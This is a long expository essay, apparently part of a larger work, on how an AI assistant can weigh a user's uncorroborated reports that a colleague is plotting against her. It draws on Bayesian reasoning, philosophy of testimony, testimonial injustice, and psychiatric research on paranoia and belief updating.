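These results disadvantage a narrator whose colleague really does something to her every week, and they depend heavily on c. If a narrator who does not track events would find an incident in only 60% of weeks, ten reports in a row have a ratio of about 135, and the probability that the colleague is plotting rises to 88%. Such a narrator would seldom produce ten in a row, so the run suggests that this one does track events. The important comparison is between c and a, that is, whether someone who sees hostility everywhere would report incidents more often than someone who accurately describes a real plot.

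The assistant can learn something about c from quiet weeks. If c is 0.99, ten incidents give a ratio of 1.9, while nine incidents and one week in which she says that nothing happened give a ratio of about 11. If c is 0.95, the quiet week helps less, raising the ratio from 2.4 to 3.9. In both cases, admitting that he left her alone for a week makes her suspicion more credible. The assistant will not hear about that week if it asks only about new incidents.

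A narrator who doesn't track events may still be slightly more likely to find an incident when there is something to find. If she finds one in 99% of weeks when he is plotting and 95% when he is not, the ratio eventually starts to climb again. But it is only 2.9 after ten weeks and takes about 100 weeks to reach 60.

In Bovens and Hartmann's model, it always helps to have the narrator tell the same incident twice, because an instrument that answers at random is unlikely to give the same answer again. Repeated reports from one instrument can even support a hypothesis more than matching reports from two. In one of their examples, the hypothesis reaches 80% with two reports from a single instrument and 77% with reports from two. But an unreliable narrator remembers what she said last week and will say it again. Claveau, in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, criticises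 the model for treating unreliable sources as randomisers. Osimani and Landes (2021), in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, add that the model never counts a long run of agreeing results from one instrument as suspicious, because it leaves out systematic bias. Setting c to 1 restores that bias, and the second telling of the missed invitation then adds almost no evidence, since both kinds of narrator would give it.

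### The ceiling on one person's word

Now suppose that a plotting colleague would do something every week without fail, so that a = 1. A plotting colleague would now produce an unbroken run of reports too, so the ratio never falls. With c still at 1, the formula becomes

1 / [r bⁿ + (1 − r)]

As n grows, bⁿ approaches 0 and the ratio approaches 1/(1 − r). With r = 0.7, this limit is 3.3, which raises a prior of 5% to about 15%. Three reports already give a ratio of 3.1, so the other seven add very little.

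Each additional report makes it less likely that an innocent colleague happened to supply all these incidents. But the reports can't rule out that she would have found incidents whether or not he is plotting. The assistant gave this a 30% chance at the start, which limits how probable her reports can make a plot. As they accumulate, the chance that she does not track events rises to about 90%, because a plot was unlikely to begin with and an innocent colleague would hardly have supplied so many incidents. For her word alone to raise the probability of a plot from 5% to 50%, the assistant would have to start about 95% sure that she tracks events. To reach 95%, it would have to start 99.7% sure. It can hardly be that sure about a stranger, so it needs evidence that doesn't depend on her reliability.

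### Another witness

Suppose a coworker, who has never discussed the colleague with her, describes three incidents from other weeks, and the assistant trusts them equally. With the original figures, each set of three reports gives a ratio of about 2.5. Multiplied together, they give about 6.5, which makes the probability 25%. Six reports from her alone give a ratio of 2.2. Agreement also makes each witness more credible. In an example in *A defense of Columbo* (2010), witnesses report the colour of a ball, and a second witness who agrees with the first raises the probability that the first told the truth from 85% to 95%.

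But the coworker has to be independent of her, which is rarer than it sounds. If she says "Everyone in the team has noticed", that is one more report from the narrator. A coworker who heard the story from her at lunch, and has watched the colleague ever since, may have come to see him as she does. Gunn and colleagues show how much a small shared fault can matter. In their example of police line-ups, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They allow a 1% chance that the police ran the line-up so badly that 90% of witnesses would pick the suspect whether or not he is guilty. If guilt and innocence start out equally likely, no number of unanimous witnesses can then make guilt 95% certain. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 has this fault, ten witnesses who agree are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

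Economists such as Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann call it correlation neglect when people treat reports with a common origin as separate evidence. The credulous listener's 59,049 is an extreme case. People can avoid the mistake when someone points out the connection. In *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020) told 100 people that three economists were each completely certain the stock market would crash, then told them that all three had studied at the same school and used the same theories. The participants became less sure of the crash and trusted the economists less, especially if the school had a bad reputation. In a second experiment, people also allowed for the connection when they didn't know whether the school was good or bad.

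Those participants read about the shared school in a plain sentence just before they answered. In the office dispute, nobody says that the missed invitation, the correction and the silence in the kitchen have a common origin. Each happened on its own day and in its own place, so they can easily look like separate pieces of evidence.

### Screenshots and other documents

Merdes and colleagues distinguish a source whose word is the evidence from one who only passes evidence on. A doctor may tell a patient that she has a disease, or tell her what a blood test showed. In the second case the patient still relies on the doctor, but only to relay the result faithfully. Similarly, when a narrator supplies a document, the model may need to rely on the narrator only to relay it faithfully.

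Whether a screenshot does this depends on its contents. If her colleague's email reads "Please check the figures next time", the hostility still comes from her interpretation. A narrator who finds an incident every week could also find an email like that every week, so c stays near 1 and the ceiling still applies. If he wrote to the manager that he wants her gone by spring, the evidence of hostility hardly depends on her interpretation.

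The assistant must then consider whether the screenshot is genuine. Suppose the probability that she obtains and sends a genuine email like this is 10% if he is plotting and 0.1% if he is not, perhaps because he was joking. Suppose there is also a 0.5% chance, either way, that she sends one that is faked or misleadingly cropped. Receiving such a screenshot is then about 17.5 times as likely if he is plotting, which raises the probability that he is from 5% to 48%. If the chance of a fake or a misleading crop is 5%, the ratio is only about 3 and the probability rises to 13%. So a screenshot can raise the probability further than her interpretations could, but the assistant's doubts about whether it is genuine still limit how far. Seeing the whole thread makes a misleading crop less likely, but it doesn't rule out a forgery, and she still chooses which threads to send.

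### A prediction that could fail

The narrator could also predict something specific her colleague will do, such as "He'll leave me off the invitation to Thursday's meeting." That prediction could turn out to be false, and she can check it without judging his motives, though she would still have to report the result honestly. A vague prediction such as "He'll find some way to undermine me this week" is no test, because a narrator with c near 1 will find that he did.

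With the figures used earlier for a missed invitation, a missing name multiplies the odds by 3. This holds whichever kind of narrator she is, so the ceiling doesn't limit its effect. After ten weekly reports with a combined ratio of 1.8, a missing name raises the ratio to 5.4 and the probability to 22%. If her name is there, the odds fall by about a fifth. A single prediction doesn't settle much, but several would also show how well she understands him, which her weekly reports cannot.

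### Learning how far to trust her

People can learn how to interpret a source's reports if they find out the truth afterwards. In *Mechanisms of mistrust* (Schulz, Streicher and colleagues, 2025), participants judged which of two policies, blue or green, was better after hearing from five experts on one of several fictional news stations. One station was usually right, one was random, one usually pointed to the wrong policy, and one favoured blue. Each expert on the blue-leaning station endorsed blue 90% of the time when blue was better, but chose at random when green was better. If only three of its five experts endorse blue, the probability that green is better is therefore about 81%.

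This blue-leaning station resembles a narrator who notices nearly all real hostility but often sees hostility that isn't there. In one experiment, 123 people learned the right answer after every trial. On average they came to follow the helpful station, rely less on the random one and believe the opposite of what the misleading one said. They also discounted the blue-leaning station's praise of blue, although many individuals missed the slant. In another experiment, 111 people saw a second panel's answers instead of the right ones, and that panel was helpful but sometimes wrong. They still told the helpful station from the misleading one, but on average they did not reliably correct for the slant. Participants in both experiments tended to assume at first that a source was helpful. An assistant has even less to learn from than the second group, because it seldom has a second source on the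 colleague.

Merdes and colleagues simulated listeners who tried to work out a source's reliability from its reports alone. Each listener received ten reports from one source and revised their trust after each, according to how well the report fitted what they already believed. When the listeners began with no information about the hypothesis, their conclusions were hardly more accurate than those of a listener who kept trust fixed at about two thirds. None of them could recognise a source that was systematically wrong. As a shortcut, the listeners kept only one number for the hypothesis and one for the source after each report, and dropped the connection between the two. With the weekly office figures, the same shortcut would bring the assistant to about 14% after ten reports, while the full calculation gives 8.7%.

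The full calculation has a different weakness in that its result depends heavily on the starting value of r. If the assistant begins 90% sure that the narrator tracks events, the ratio peaks at 6.4 after four reports and is still 4.1 after ten. If it begins 70% sure, the ratio after ten reports is 1.8. Two assistants with these starting values will come to agree only slowly, as the unbroken run of reports makes both of them doubt her. If a plotting colleague never has a quiet week (a = 1), they will never agree about him, because the first will end up 34% sure that he is plotting and the second 15%.

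### Shocking reports

A report can be so improbable that it mainly raises doubts about who sent it. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, give the example of a text message that asks for money. Suppose relatives and acquaintances are both twice as likely to ask when they need help, but relatives ask fairly often and acquaintances almost never do. A reader who trusts every message should treat both requests as equally strong evidence of need, because the likelihood ratio is 2 for each. With their figures and a 1% chance that any given message comes from a scammer who always asks for money, the ratio stays close to 2 for a relative but drops to 1.01 for an acquaintance.

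A narrator might report that her colleague has hidden a tracking device in her bag. If a plotting colleague would do this 1% of the time and an innocent one 0.01%, a listener who takes her word for it multiplies the odds that the colleague is plotting by 100. But if a narrator who does not track events would also have a 1% chance of coming to believe it, the multiplier with r = 0.7 is only about 3.3. A shocking incident then counts for little more than a few ordinary ones, unless there is evidence besides her word, such as the device itself.

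Participants in a study by Madsen and colleagues reacted to surprise this way. When an economist predicted a crash they had thought unlikely, they came to think the crash more likely and trusted the economist less. Their trust in that economist rose again after two others agreed, although the first had said nothing further. The narrator's later reports can't restore trust in her like this if they share whatever fault made her first report doubtful.

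### When trust and belief feed each other

Trust can also grow without any outside check. Asher and Hunter (2022), in *When learning becomes impossible*, describe a reader of partisan news who believes the reports because the source seems trustworthy, and trusts the source because its reports fit those beliefs. In their example, the reader starts 60% sure that the source deserves trust. Each new instalment is four times more probable if the source deserves trust than if it doesn't, so trust rises to 86%, then 96%, then 99%. This can happen even if the new instalments only repeat old content.

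The trap depends on what the listener expects from a bad source. If an untrustworthy outlet would print the same things, repetition shouldn't raise trust at all. In the office example, c is the assistant's estimate of how likely a narrator who does not track events is to find something in a given week. If the assistant sets c at 0.2, five weekly reports raise its trust in the narrator from 70% to over 99%, and its belief in the plot from 5% to 92%. If it sets c at 1, the same reports lower its trust to 7%. The assistant cannot learn the right value of c from the reports themselves.

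Asher and Hunter find the trap hardest to escape when the source has an answer to every objection in advance. They also assume that the reader doubts whatever the trusted source leaves out. They consider this a mild assumption, but it would be a poor one here, since the narrator can't know most of what her colleague does. She may well have an answer ready for anyone who defends him, though. If she has said that he is charming to everyone else, the manager's praise can look like proof of how well he hides his plotting. Praise supports the suspicion only if a plotting colleague is more likely to receive it than an innocent one, and in that case a lack of praise would have to count in his favour. An assistant can't count the manager's praise as evidence of a plot if it would have counted the manager's criticism of him as evidence too.

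## When is a person's word reason enough to believe?

In the weekly example, the assistant started out 70% sure that the narrator tracks events, and much depended on that figure. Philosophers have disagreed since the eighteenth century about where initial trust in a stranger should come from. Some think a listener needs evidence that a speaker is reliable, while others think a listener may believe her unless there is a reason not to. This section applies their views to an assistant throughout, which is an inference because they had human listeners in mind.

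### Evidence first, or trust first?

David Hume held that people believe witnesses because experience has shown them that testimony usually matches the facts. Philosophers call this view reductionism, because it reduces trust in testimony to perception, memory and inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists require positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and those reasons can't ultimately rest on testimony. Global reductionists want evidence that people in general tell the truth. Such evidence is hard to get, since nobody can personally check much of history or medicine, and checking one person's word against another's soon becomes circular. Local reductionists want evidence only about this speaker on this occasion.

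In *Against Gullibility* (1994), Elizabeth Fricker defends the local version. She argues that a speaker is trustworthy about a particular statement if she is sincere and competent, meaning that if she sincerely said it, it would be true. A listener should always be alert for signs that either is missing, but may presume sincerity if nothing suggests otherwise, and competence on subjects that people nearly always get right. Fricker's examples of such subjects are familiar things in plain view, very recent events in the speaker's own life, and basic facts such as her name and where she works. On other subjects, the listener needs to know something about the speaker's abilities and circumstances.

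Anti-reductionists think people have a right to believe what they hear without first collecting evidence that the speaker is reliable. Thomas Reid, writing in 1764, thought God had given people a disposition to tell the truth and a matching one to believe others. Among modern defenders, C. A. J. Coady argued that global reductionism is circular, and Tyler Burge proposed that a person may accept any intelligible statement presented as true unless there are stronger reasons not to, which philosophers call defeaters.

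Everyday examples support both sides. A traveller in a new country who asks a passer-by for directions seems entitled to believe the answer, although she knows nothing about him. Small children learn from their parents before they can check whether their parents are reliable. But believing an anonymous blogger just because you have no reason to doubt him seems careless.

If the narrator says that she received no invitation to the planning meeting, Burge and Fricker would both let the assistant believe her. They seem to disagree when she says that her colleague wants her gone. Burge's principle still lets the assistant believe her unless there is a defeater, but Fricker might not, because it is doubtful that people nearly always get a colleague's intentions right.

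*Dualism in the Epistemology of Testimony and the Ability Intuition* (Palermos, 2011) describes Jennifer Lackey's position between reductionism and anti-reductionism. To argue against reductionism, Lackey describes Max, who has found Ethel reliable for ten years. During a personal crisis he knows nothing about, Ethel tells him that someone has stolen her purse, though she has no reason to think so. By coincidence, someone has. Max has excellent reasons for his belief, and it is true, but it isn't knowledge because Ethel's report was unreliable. To argue against anti-reductionism, Lackey describes a man who finds a diary that an alien has dropped. The diary appears to be in English and records that tigers have eaten some of the alien's companions. Even if it is accurate and the man has no reason to doubt it, believing it would be irrational because he knows nothing about aliens or their diaries.

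Lackey therefore puts requirements on both parties. The speaker's report must be reliable, and the listener must be able to notice warning signs, have no undefeated reason for doubt, and have some positive reason to believe. The setting must also be one where people can expect reliable reports. The positive reason only has to keep the belief from being irrational, and it may come from the context, the type of report or the type of speaker. The assistant has such a reason to believe that no invitation came, because people are usually right about that sort of thing. But Max's case shows that a listener can do everything right and still fail to learn the truth from someone. The assistant is in a worse position because it lacks Max's ten years of experience.

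### Trusting with one's eyes open

Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues taught people invented facts about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", and told them after each one whether it was true or false. When the researchers distracted participants during some of these verdicts, the participants remembered those false statements as true, as the researchers had expected. This seems to show that people believe statements automatically and doubt them only afterwards. But Sperber, Clément and colleagues point out in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that nothing of interest follows from learning that a Monishna is not a star. When other researchers used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", participants no longer believed them automatically.

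Sperber and colleagues argue that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation, which they call epistemic vigilance. They contrast vigilance with blind trust, and they think ordinary trust depends on vigilance. People can walk through a crowded street at ease because they keep half an eye on one another and pay closer attention when someone behaves oddly. A vigilant listener considers whether the source is competent and well-meaning, and whether the content fits what the listener already believes. If a listener thinks Gil is a doctor and a trusted friend says Gil is only 22, the listener has to give up either that belief or some trust in the friend.

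On this view, the assistant can trust the narrator and still notice that her conclusion fits badly with what it knows about offices, where most missed invitations have ordinary explanations. Its vigilance might also affect what she tells it. Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, argues that speakers are honest largely because listeners are on their guard. If so, a narrator who finds that her assistant accepts everything has less reason to be careful than she would with a friend who asks awkward questions.

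### What she saw and what she concluded

In an example from Sperber and colleagues, Andy remarks that his friend Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend. Barbara replies that Steve has been visiting New York a lot. She hopes Andy will conclude that Steve has a girlfriend there. Andy may take her word for the visits, but whether he accepts the conclusion depends on how well the visits support it.

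The narrator's account contains both sorts of claim. "He left me off the invitation" is like the claim about the visits to New York, and "he wants me gone" is like the claim about the girlfriend. The assistant can take her word that he left her off the invitation and judge for itself how strongly that suggests a plot.

She observed only that no invitation arrived, so even "he left me off" is an inference. Someone else may have drawn up the list, and if he did leave her off on purpose, he may only have wanted a shorter meeting. Default trust is strongest for what she observed, and each further step towards "he wants me gone" needs its own support.

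Burge's principle doesn't separate observations from inferences, so an anti-reductionist needs a defeater to believe the narrator about the missing email but not about her colleague's motive. *Insult and Injustice in Epistemic Partiality* (Warman, 2023) describes two types. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as an email showing that the colleague asked someone to invite her. An undermining defeater weakens the link between the speaker's evidence and her claim. The narrator may supply one when she explains why she thinks he wants her gone, because the assistant can then see that her reasons don't fully support her conclusion. Reductionists and anti-reductionists may therefore give the assistant much the same advice about his motive.

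But the narrator may know more than she can put into words. She has heard her colleague's tone of voice for years, while the assistant has only a few typed sentences. Fricker accepts that people can often tell whether someone is sincere without being able to say which cues they noticed, and it would be unreasonable to demand a list. If the narrator can read her colleague, her judgment that he wants her gone is evidence beyond the incidents she reports. The assistant would need some reason to think she can, such as her having correctly predicted his behaviour before.

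### Does a motive or strong emotion count against her?

Suppose the assistant learns that the narrator and her colleague are competing for the same promotion. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, whom one can generally trust about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. The narrator's rivalry is likewise an undermining defeater, which casts doubt on her sincerity and on her choice of what to report but is not evidence that her colleague sent the invitation. If the assistant stopped relying on her word altogether, it would return to its prior, and the motive alone would give it no reason to go below that.

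The motive also has to be more than wanting the assistant to believe her. Everyone who complains about a colleague wants to be believed, including people whose colleagues really are plotting, so treating that as a defeater would rule out every complaint. The rivalry could also give him a motive to plot against her.

Ethel's case shows how distress can make a normally reliable person unreliable. It affects competence more than sincerity, and some claims more than others. An upset narrator can still tell whether an email arrived, but she may be worse at judging why someone fell silent in the kitchen. Yet a real plot would upset her too. If she would be about equally upset with or without a plot, her distress is little evidence either way, though it can make her interpretations less reliable. Distress that began before the incidents and had another cause, as Ethel's did, is a stronger reason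 for doubt than distress that the incidents themselves could explain.

Lackey also recognises normative defeaters, which are doubts that a listener ought to have given the available evidence, even if they don't come to mind. The doubt raised by not having heard the colleague's side is plausibly one. An assistant doesn't gain a right to believe her account by never thinking about his. This defeater mostly affects her claim about his intentions. It would apply to anyone who described a quarrel alone, so it doesn't reflect on her personally.

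Fricker relies on tone and manner to reveal insincerity, and a typed message has neither. The assistant may lose little without them, because Sperber and colleagues cite research showing that people struggle to detect lies from behaviour, even with training and even when the liars are three years old. Honest mistakes are even harder to spot, as Fricker acknowledges, and all of a sincere narrator's mistakes are honest.

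### The harm of doubting too easily

Miranda Fricker (not Elizabeth Fricker) introduced the idea of testimonial injustice in 2007. It occurs when prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. For example, a listener who thinks women exaggerate slights might believe the narrator less for that reason. To the listener, this prejudice works just like an undermining defeater. If a man reported the same incidents with the same distress and the assistant believed him more, its doubts about her would be at least partly prejudice.

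Doubting someone can also insult them. Warman discusses a story by David Foster Wallace in which a wife tells her husband that he snores, and he insists that she must be dreaming it. By refusing to believe her, he implies that she can't tell dreams from waking life. Drawing on work by Allan Hazlett and Finlay Malcolm, Warman argues that refusing a person's word insults her if it expresses unreasonable doubt about her competence or honesty. An assistant that questioned whether the invitation was missing would risk this insult, because the user is well placed to know. Saying "I can't tell from this what he intended" implies much less about her, since nobody could tell that from one missing email.

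Burge's principle also supports believing people who report sexual harassment. A listener who knows only the names and the charge has no stronger reason to reject the charge, so the listener may accept it. Such a report often describes what the accuser saw, heard or felt, and a claim like "He put his hand on my leg" is close to the subjects on which even Elizabeth Fricker presumes that speakers are competent. The argument gives much less support to "He wants me gone", which is a conclusion about his mind. If the narrator said that her colleague had touched her, the assistant would make a serious mistake by treating this as merely her interpretation.

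Experience of mistreatment may make someone a better judge of it. *Social Epistemology*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes Nancy Hartsock's view that marginalised people who engage in political activism are especially likely to understand the conditions of their marginalisation. Similarly, a woman whose colleagues have pushed her out of a job before might recognise early signs that others would miss, although the same experience could lead her to see signs that aren't there.

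### What a listener may owe the colleague

Basu argues in *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other* that an unfair belief can wrong someone even if nobody acts on it. In one of her cases, Mark has been sober for eight months and resists drinking at a reception, but comes home with another guest's wine on his sleeve. His partner, Maria, smells it and concludes that he has been drinking. Basu thinks Maria owes him an apology, even though the evidence pointed that way. In another case, a security guard believes that a customer has stolen the purse she is carrying, but he dislikes his employer and does nothing. Basu thinks he has still wronged the customer. People care how others see them, and she argues that we owe it to them not to treat them merely as objects whose behaviour we predict. The colleague may therefore have a complaint against a listener who decides that he is a plotter, even if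 he never hears of it.

This view is controversial. Marušić and White (2018), in *How Can Beliefs Wrong?*, argue that beliefs can wrong people but explain why this is puzzling. Moral considerations have no bearing on whether a belief is true, so they seem to be the wrong sort of reason for holding or dropping it. They also seem to have no role if the evidence already settles what to believe. *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* denies that beliefs can wrong people.

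A more modest claim gives the colleague some protection. Basu (2020), in *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, distinguishes the view that beliefs can wrong people from moral encroachment, the view that morality affects whether a belief is justified. On a common version of moral encroachment, a listener needs more evidence for a belief that could do someone serious harm. Elizabeth Fricker makes the related point that people are less willing to accept testimony without checking when it matters a great deal whether it is true. Believing that the colleague forgot an invitation would then take less evidence than believing that he wants to end her career.

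*Belief, blame, and inquiry (2023)* argues that if beliefs can wrong people, probabilities perhaps cannot, because forming a belief closes inquiry while revising a probability does not. On that view, the assistant does not wrong the colleague by giving the plot a 14% chance, though it might by concluding that he is guilty. It is unclear whether a language model has beliefs that could wrong anyone. The narrator certainly does, and the assistant shares some responsibility if its answer persuades her to stop looking for other explanations.

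The same considerations apply to the narrator, because "she is paranoid" is also a damaging belief about a person, and the assistant has little evidence for it. The assistant can be fair to the absent party and still consider evidence against them. Basu describes Mary, who is cheating on Hannah. When Hannah asks whom she has been texting, Mary acts hurt and says Hannah would trust her if she loved her. A narrator who asks an assistant about her partner's messages could be in Hannah's position. If so, an assistant that urged her to think better of her partner would be helping the partner deceive her.

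### Friend, witness or judge?

Sarah Stroud and Simon Keller argue that friends owe one another more than an impartial assessment. In Stroud's example, someone tells you that your friend Sam slept with a person, never returned their calls and knowingly broke their heart. Stroud thinks a good friend will examine this story more sceptically than usual and look harder for a kinder interpretation, even if the evidence doesn't support the resulting belief. In Keller's example, Eric goes to hear his friend Rebecca read her poetry at a café where most of the poetry is bad. Keller thinks that, as her friend, Eric should listen in a way that makes him more likely to think her poems are good. Both philosophers accept limits to this partiality, and Eric may still have to conclude that the poems are bad.

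*Friendship and Epistemic Norms (2013)* replies that friendship doesn't require bias. Eric can pay more attention to what is good in the poems and form only justified beliefs about it. The paper also questions research that Stroud cites as evidence that people have flattering illusions about those they love. The researchers had no objective measure of the partners' traits, so they compared people's ratings of their partners with the partners' ratings of themselves. If a man rates his own honesty at 9 out of 9 and his wife rates it at 6, this method counts her as having a negative illusion, though she may be right. Friends who see each other accurately can also help each other recognise their faults.

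Even if Stroud and Keller are right, an assistant that acted as the narrator's friend would not have to believe in the plot. The bias they defend concerns a friend's own character and actions. It might lead the assistant to assume that the narrator is honest and wasn't at fault over the figures, which would give her story some indirect support, but it wouldn't require thinking badly of her colleague. In the story about Sam, the accused person's friends owe him partiality, and that partiality disadvantages the accuser. Warman considers the accuser's side and argues that even protecting a friend doesn't justify doing someone a testimonial injustice.

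An assistant has another reason to avoid such loyalty, because the colleague may be describing the same quarrel to the same model in another conversation. If the model sided with whoever was typing, it could tell each of them that the other was to blame.

The assistant is not a witness, because it saw none of the events. If the narrator tells her manager that even the assistant thinks he is plotting, she is repeating her own account in different words, not adding a second source.

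The assistant has no ties to either party, so it can be as impartial as a judge. But unlike a judge, it hears only one side and cannot make anyone produce documents, so it has no basis for a verdict on the colleague. Its position is closer to that of an adviser meeting a client for the first time. The adviser can take her word that the invitation never came and help her plan, while treating what the colleague intended as an open question.

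## How does suspicion shape what a person notices and reports?

In the weekly example, c was the probability that a narrator who does not track events would find an incident in a given week, and the assistant had to guess it. Research in computational psychiatry, which uses mathematical models of learning and decision-making to study mental illness, suggests that suspicion might raise c. Researchers have people play simple games, fit a model to their choices and check which parts of the model are associated with suspicion. The results suggest that suspicion can affect what a person looks for, how she interprets what she finds and whom she avoids, so it can produce some of the evidence that seems to confirm it.

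Most suspicious people are not ill. Suspicion ranges from passing thoughts to persecutory delusions, which are fixed false beliefs about being harmed and are common in psychosis. Many of the studies recruited ordinary volunteers online and used "high paranoia" to mean a high score on a questionnaire. None of the studies looked at people describing a quarrel to an assistant, so applying their findings to the narrator is an inference.

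Suspicion may affect what seems worth noticing. Psychologists use the term aberrant salience for when neutral or familiar things seem important. Samson, Livet and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning and interpretation cognitive biases related to psychotic characteristics*, graded the evidence from 16 meta-analyses. In healthy people, they found moderate-quality evidence of a very large association between aberrant salience and psychotic-like experiences, which are mild versions of psychotic symptoms. Researchers measured aberrant salience with a questionnaire, and some of the association may come from asking about similar experiences twice. If the association is real, the narrator could treat a closed door as an incident when most people would soon forget it.

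### Deciding on little evidence

The beads task measures how much evidence people want before they decide. A computer shows two jars of coloured beads, one with 60 blue beads for every 40 red and the other with the reverse. It picks a jar and shows beads from it one at a time. After each bead, the participant either says which jar the beads are coming from or asks for another bead, up to 20. Deciding after one or two beads counts as jumping to conclusions.

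Tripoli, Quattrone and colleagues (2021), in *Jumping to conclusions, general intelligence, and psychosis liability*, showed every participant the same sequence of beads, which began blue, red, red, blue. The first bead makes the mostly blue jar 60% likely, and the second brings it back to 50%, so anyone who decides after two beads is guessing. Even after the 14th bead, when the evidence is strongest, the probability of the likelier jar is only 92%.

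The researchers compared 817 people in a first episode of psychosis with 1,294 people from the general population. After adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and country, the patients saw 1.4 fewer beads on average before deciding. But they scored about 17 points lower on an IQ test, and adjusting for IQ as well cut the difference to 0.3 beads, which could be due to chance. The researchers estimated that IQ accounted for 79% of the original difference. The illness may itself have lowered the patients' scores, so this doesn't show whether the illness or the lower scores came first.

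Among the patients, early decisions were not associated with stronger delusions, but in the general population, people with more psychotic-like experiences decided earlier even when the researchers controlled for IQ. Each person did the task only once, and some may have misunderstood it. The meta-analyses that Samson and colleagues reviewed also had mixed results. Among people with delusions, the number of beads people saw before deciding was barely associated with the severity of their delusions, although extremely early decisions were associated with delusions.

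A narrator who decides early may stop looking for other explanations. If the missed invitation convinces her that her colleague wants her gone, she has little reason to find out who drew up the list or whether anyone else was left off it. Her account to the assistant then omits these facts because she never looked for them. According to *Active information sampling in health and disease* (2025), people tend to jump to conclusions more when the subject is emotional or concerns them personally, as in a quarrel at work.

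### Holding on to a first impression

*Using machine learning to predict persecutory beliefs* (2025) describes another task, which measures how people respond to evidence that contradicts their first impression. Participants read three sentences about a situation, one at a time, and after each they rate four interpretations from 0 to 10. The correct interpretation seems unlikely at first and becomes more plausible with each sentence. Two others, the lures, seem plausible at first and then become less so, and the fourth is absurd throughout. The score is how far the ratings of the lures fall between the first sentence and the third. A small fall indicates a bias against disconfirmatory evidence.

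Suppose people read three sentences in order: "Anna wasn't invited to a meeting," "The organiser wanted a short meeting," and "He asked Anna for her views beforehand." "The organiser dislikes Anna" is plausible after the first sentence but much less so after the third. Someone with the bias might lower their plausibility rating only from 7 to 6, while others lower it to 2.

People with schizophrenia and current delusions show this bias more than healthy people do, but Samson and colleagues rated the evidence as poor or poor to moderate. The samples were small and the analyses did not allow for confounding factors, so differences in cognitive ability could explain part of this result too. They found better evidence on belief inflexibility, which researchers often measure by asking people whether they could be mistaken about their delusion and how they would react to a hypothetical contradiction.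 Inflexible people were more convinced of their delusions. However, these questions are about the delusion itself, so the measures of inflexibility and conviction may partly overlap.

A suspicious narrator's bias would affect how she interprets events more than what she reports. She might mention that her colleague asked for her views before the meeting and still be sure that he wants her gone. The assistant could then find an innocent explanation in her own messages.

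### Expecting people to change

Someone who has a good experience with a person or a deck of cards must also judge whether it will last. Reed, Uddenberg, Corlett and colleagues (2020) studied this with a card game in *Paranoia as a deficit in non-social belief updating*. Participants chose among three decks 160 times. A win added 100 points and a loss subtracted 50. At first the best deck won 90% of the time, the middle one 50% and the worst 10%. The players knew that the best deck might change, but not that the decks would swap chances whenever a player had picked the best one on nine of ten turns, or that the chances would become 80%, 40% and 20% halfway through. After each loss, a player had to decide whether it was bad luck or a sign that the deck had changed.

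The researchers tested 32 people in a laboratory, 11 of them with high paranoia, and then 307 people online, 73 of them with high paranoia. Across the four online versions of the game, people with high paranoia abandoned a deck that had just won more often than other participants did. In the version that matched the laboratory game, they did this after 13% of wins in the first half and 12% in the second, compared with 4% and 2% for everyone else. The laboratory difference was in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

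To explain the switching, the researchers fitted a model that infers three layers of belief from a player's choices: whether the last card won, how good each deck is, and how often the decks change. Players high in paranoia tended to expect more change from the start and to be quicker to take a surprising result as a sign that the decks had changed. Online, these differences were clear only when the game became harder halfway through. Rats given repeated doses of methamphetamine, a drug that can make people paranoid, behaved similarly in a comparable task. Neither the card game nor the rats' task involved other people.

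Reed and colleagues suggest that a readiness to see change could lead people to reclassify allies as enemies. In the office, one cool morning might convince the narrator that a friendly colleague has turned against her and that her earlier good experiences with him are out of date. In the 30-day example, six slights and 24 days without one had a likelihood ratio of 1.75. Suppose four of the slights came in the last ten days. If she thinks he turned against her ten days ago and counts only those days, the ratio is about 18, which raises a probability of 5% to 49%. That overstates the evidence, because she chose the date after seeing where the slights fell. But she might sincerely leave out the first 20 days because she believes they don't reflect his current attitude.

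Later studies have found the same switching. *Paranoia and belief updating during a crisis* (2021) found it with cards and when players chose among three collaborators who could raise or lower their score. *Different learning aberrations relate to delusion-like beliefs with different contents* (2024) also found it, but paranoia explained only about 3% of the variation. Switching also did not differ between people at high clinical risk of psychosis, people seeking help for other problems and healthy people. Switching is therefore very weak evidence about whether a person is ill.

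Switching decks after a win isn't specific to paranoia. In *Excessive Switching in OCD and Paranoia Arises From Different Deficits in Belief-Updating*, Freeland, Suthaharan and colleagues (2026) reanalysed data from 403 people and found that those with more symptoms of obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) also switched more after wins. In their model, the causes appeared to differ. Paranoia was associated with slow learning about how often the decks change, and OCD symptoms with slow learning about which deck is most rewarding. However, when the researchers tested the model on simulated players, it recovered learning about how often the decks change only moderately well, and they expect a better model exists. *Anhedonia and Anxious Arousal Are Associated With Distinct Expectations About the Statistics* (2026) reports that anxiety was associated with more switching after good outcomes when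 players were avoiding losses than when they were seeking gains, even after accounting for paranoia.

People who expect change don't always act on it. *Self-Reflection Protects Behavior from Volatile Beliefs Linked to Paranoia* (Suthaharan, Castiello and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rate how clearly 486 players explained their strategy after the game. Expecting change predicted switching less strongly among players who explained their strategy clearly. The study cannot show that reflecting caused the difference, but two narrators with the same suspicion may behave quite differently at work.

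### Guessing at motives

A suspicion about a colleague is mainly about his motives. Researchers study motives with the dictator game, in which one player divides some money and the other has to accept the result. *Dopamine manipulations modulate paranoid social inferences in healthy people* describes a version with £0.10 at stake in each round, of which the partner takes half or all. One partner always takes half, another always takes all, and a third is equally likely to do either. A partner who takes everything could be greedy, malicious or both. After each round, the participant rates how much the partner wanted to earn more and how much the partner wanted to reduce the participant's bonus.

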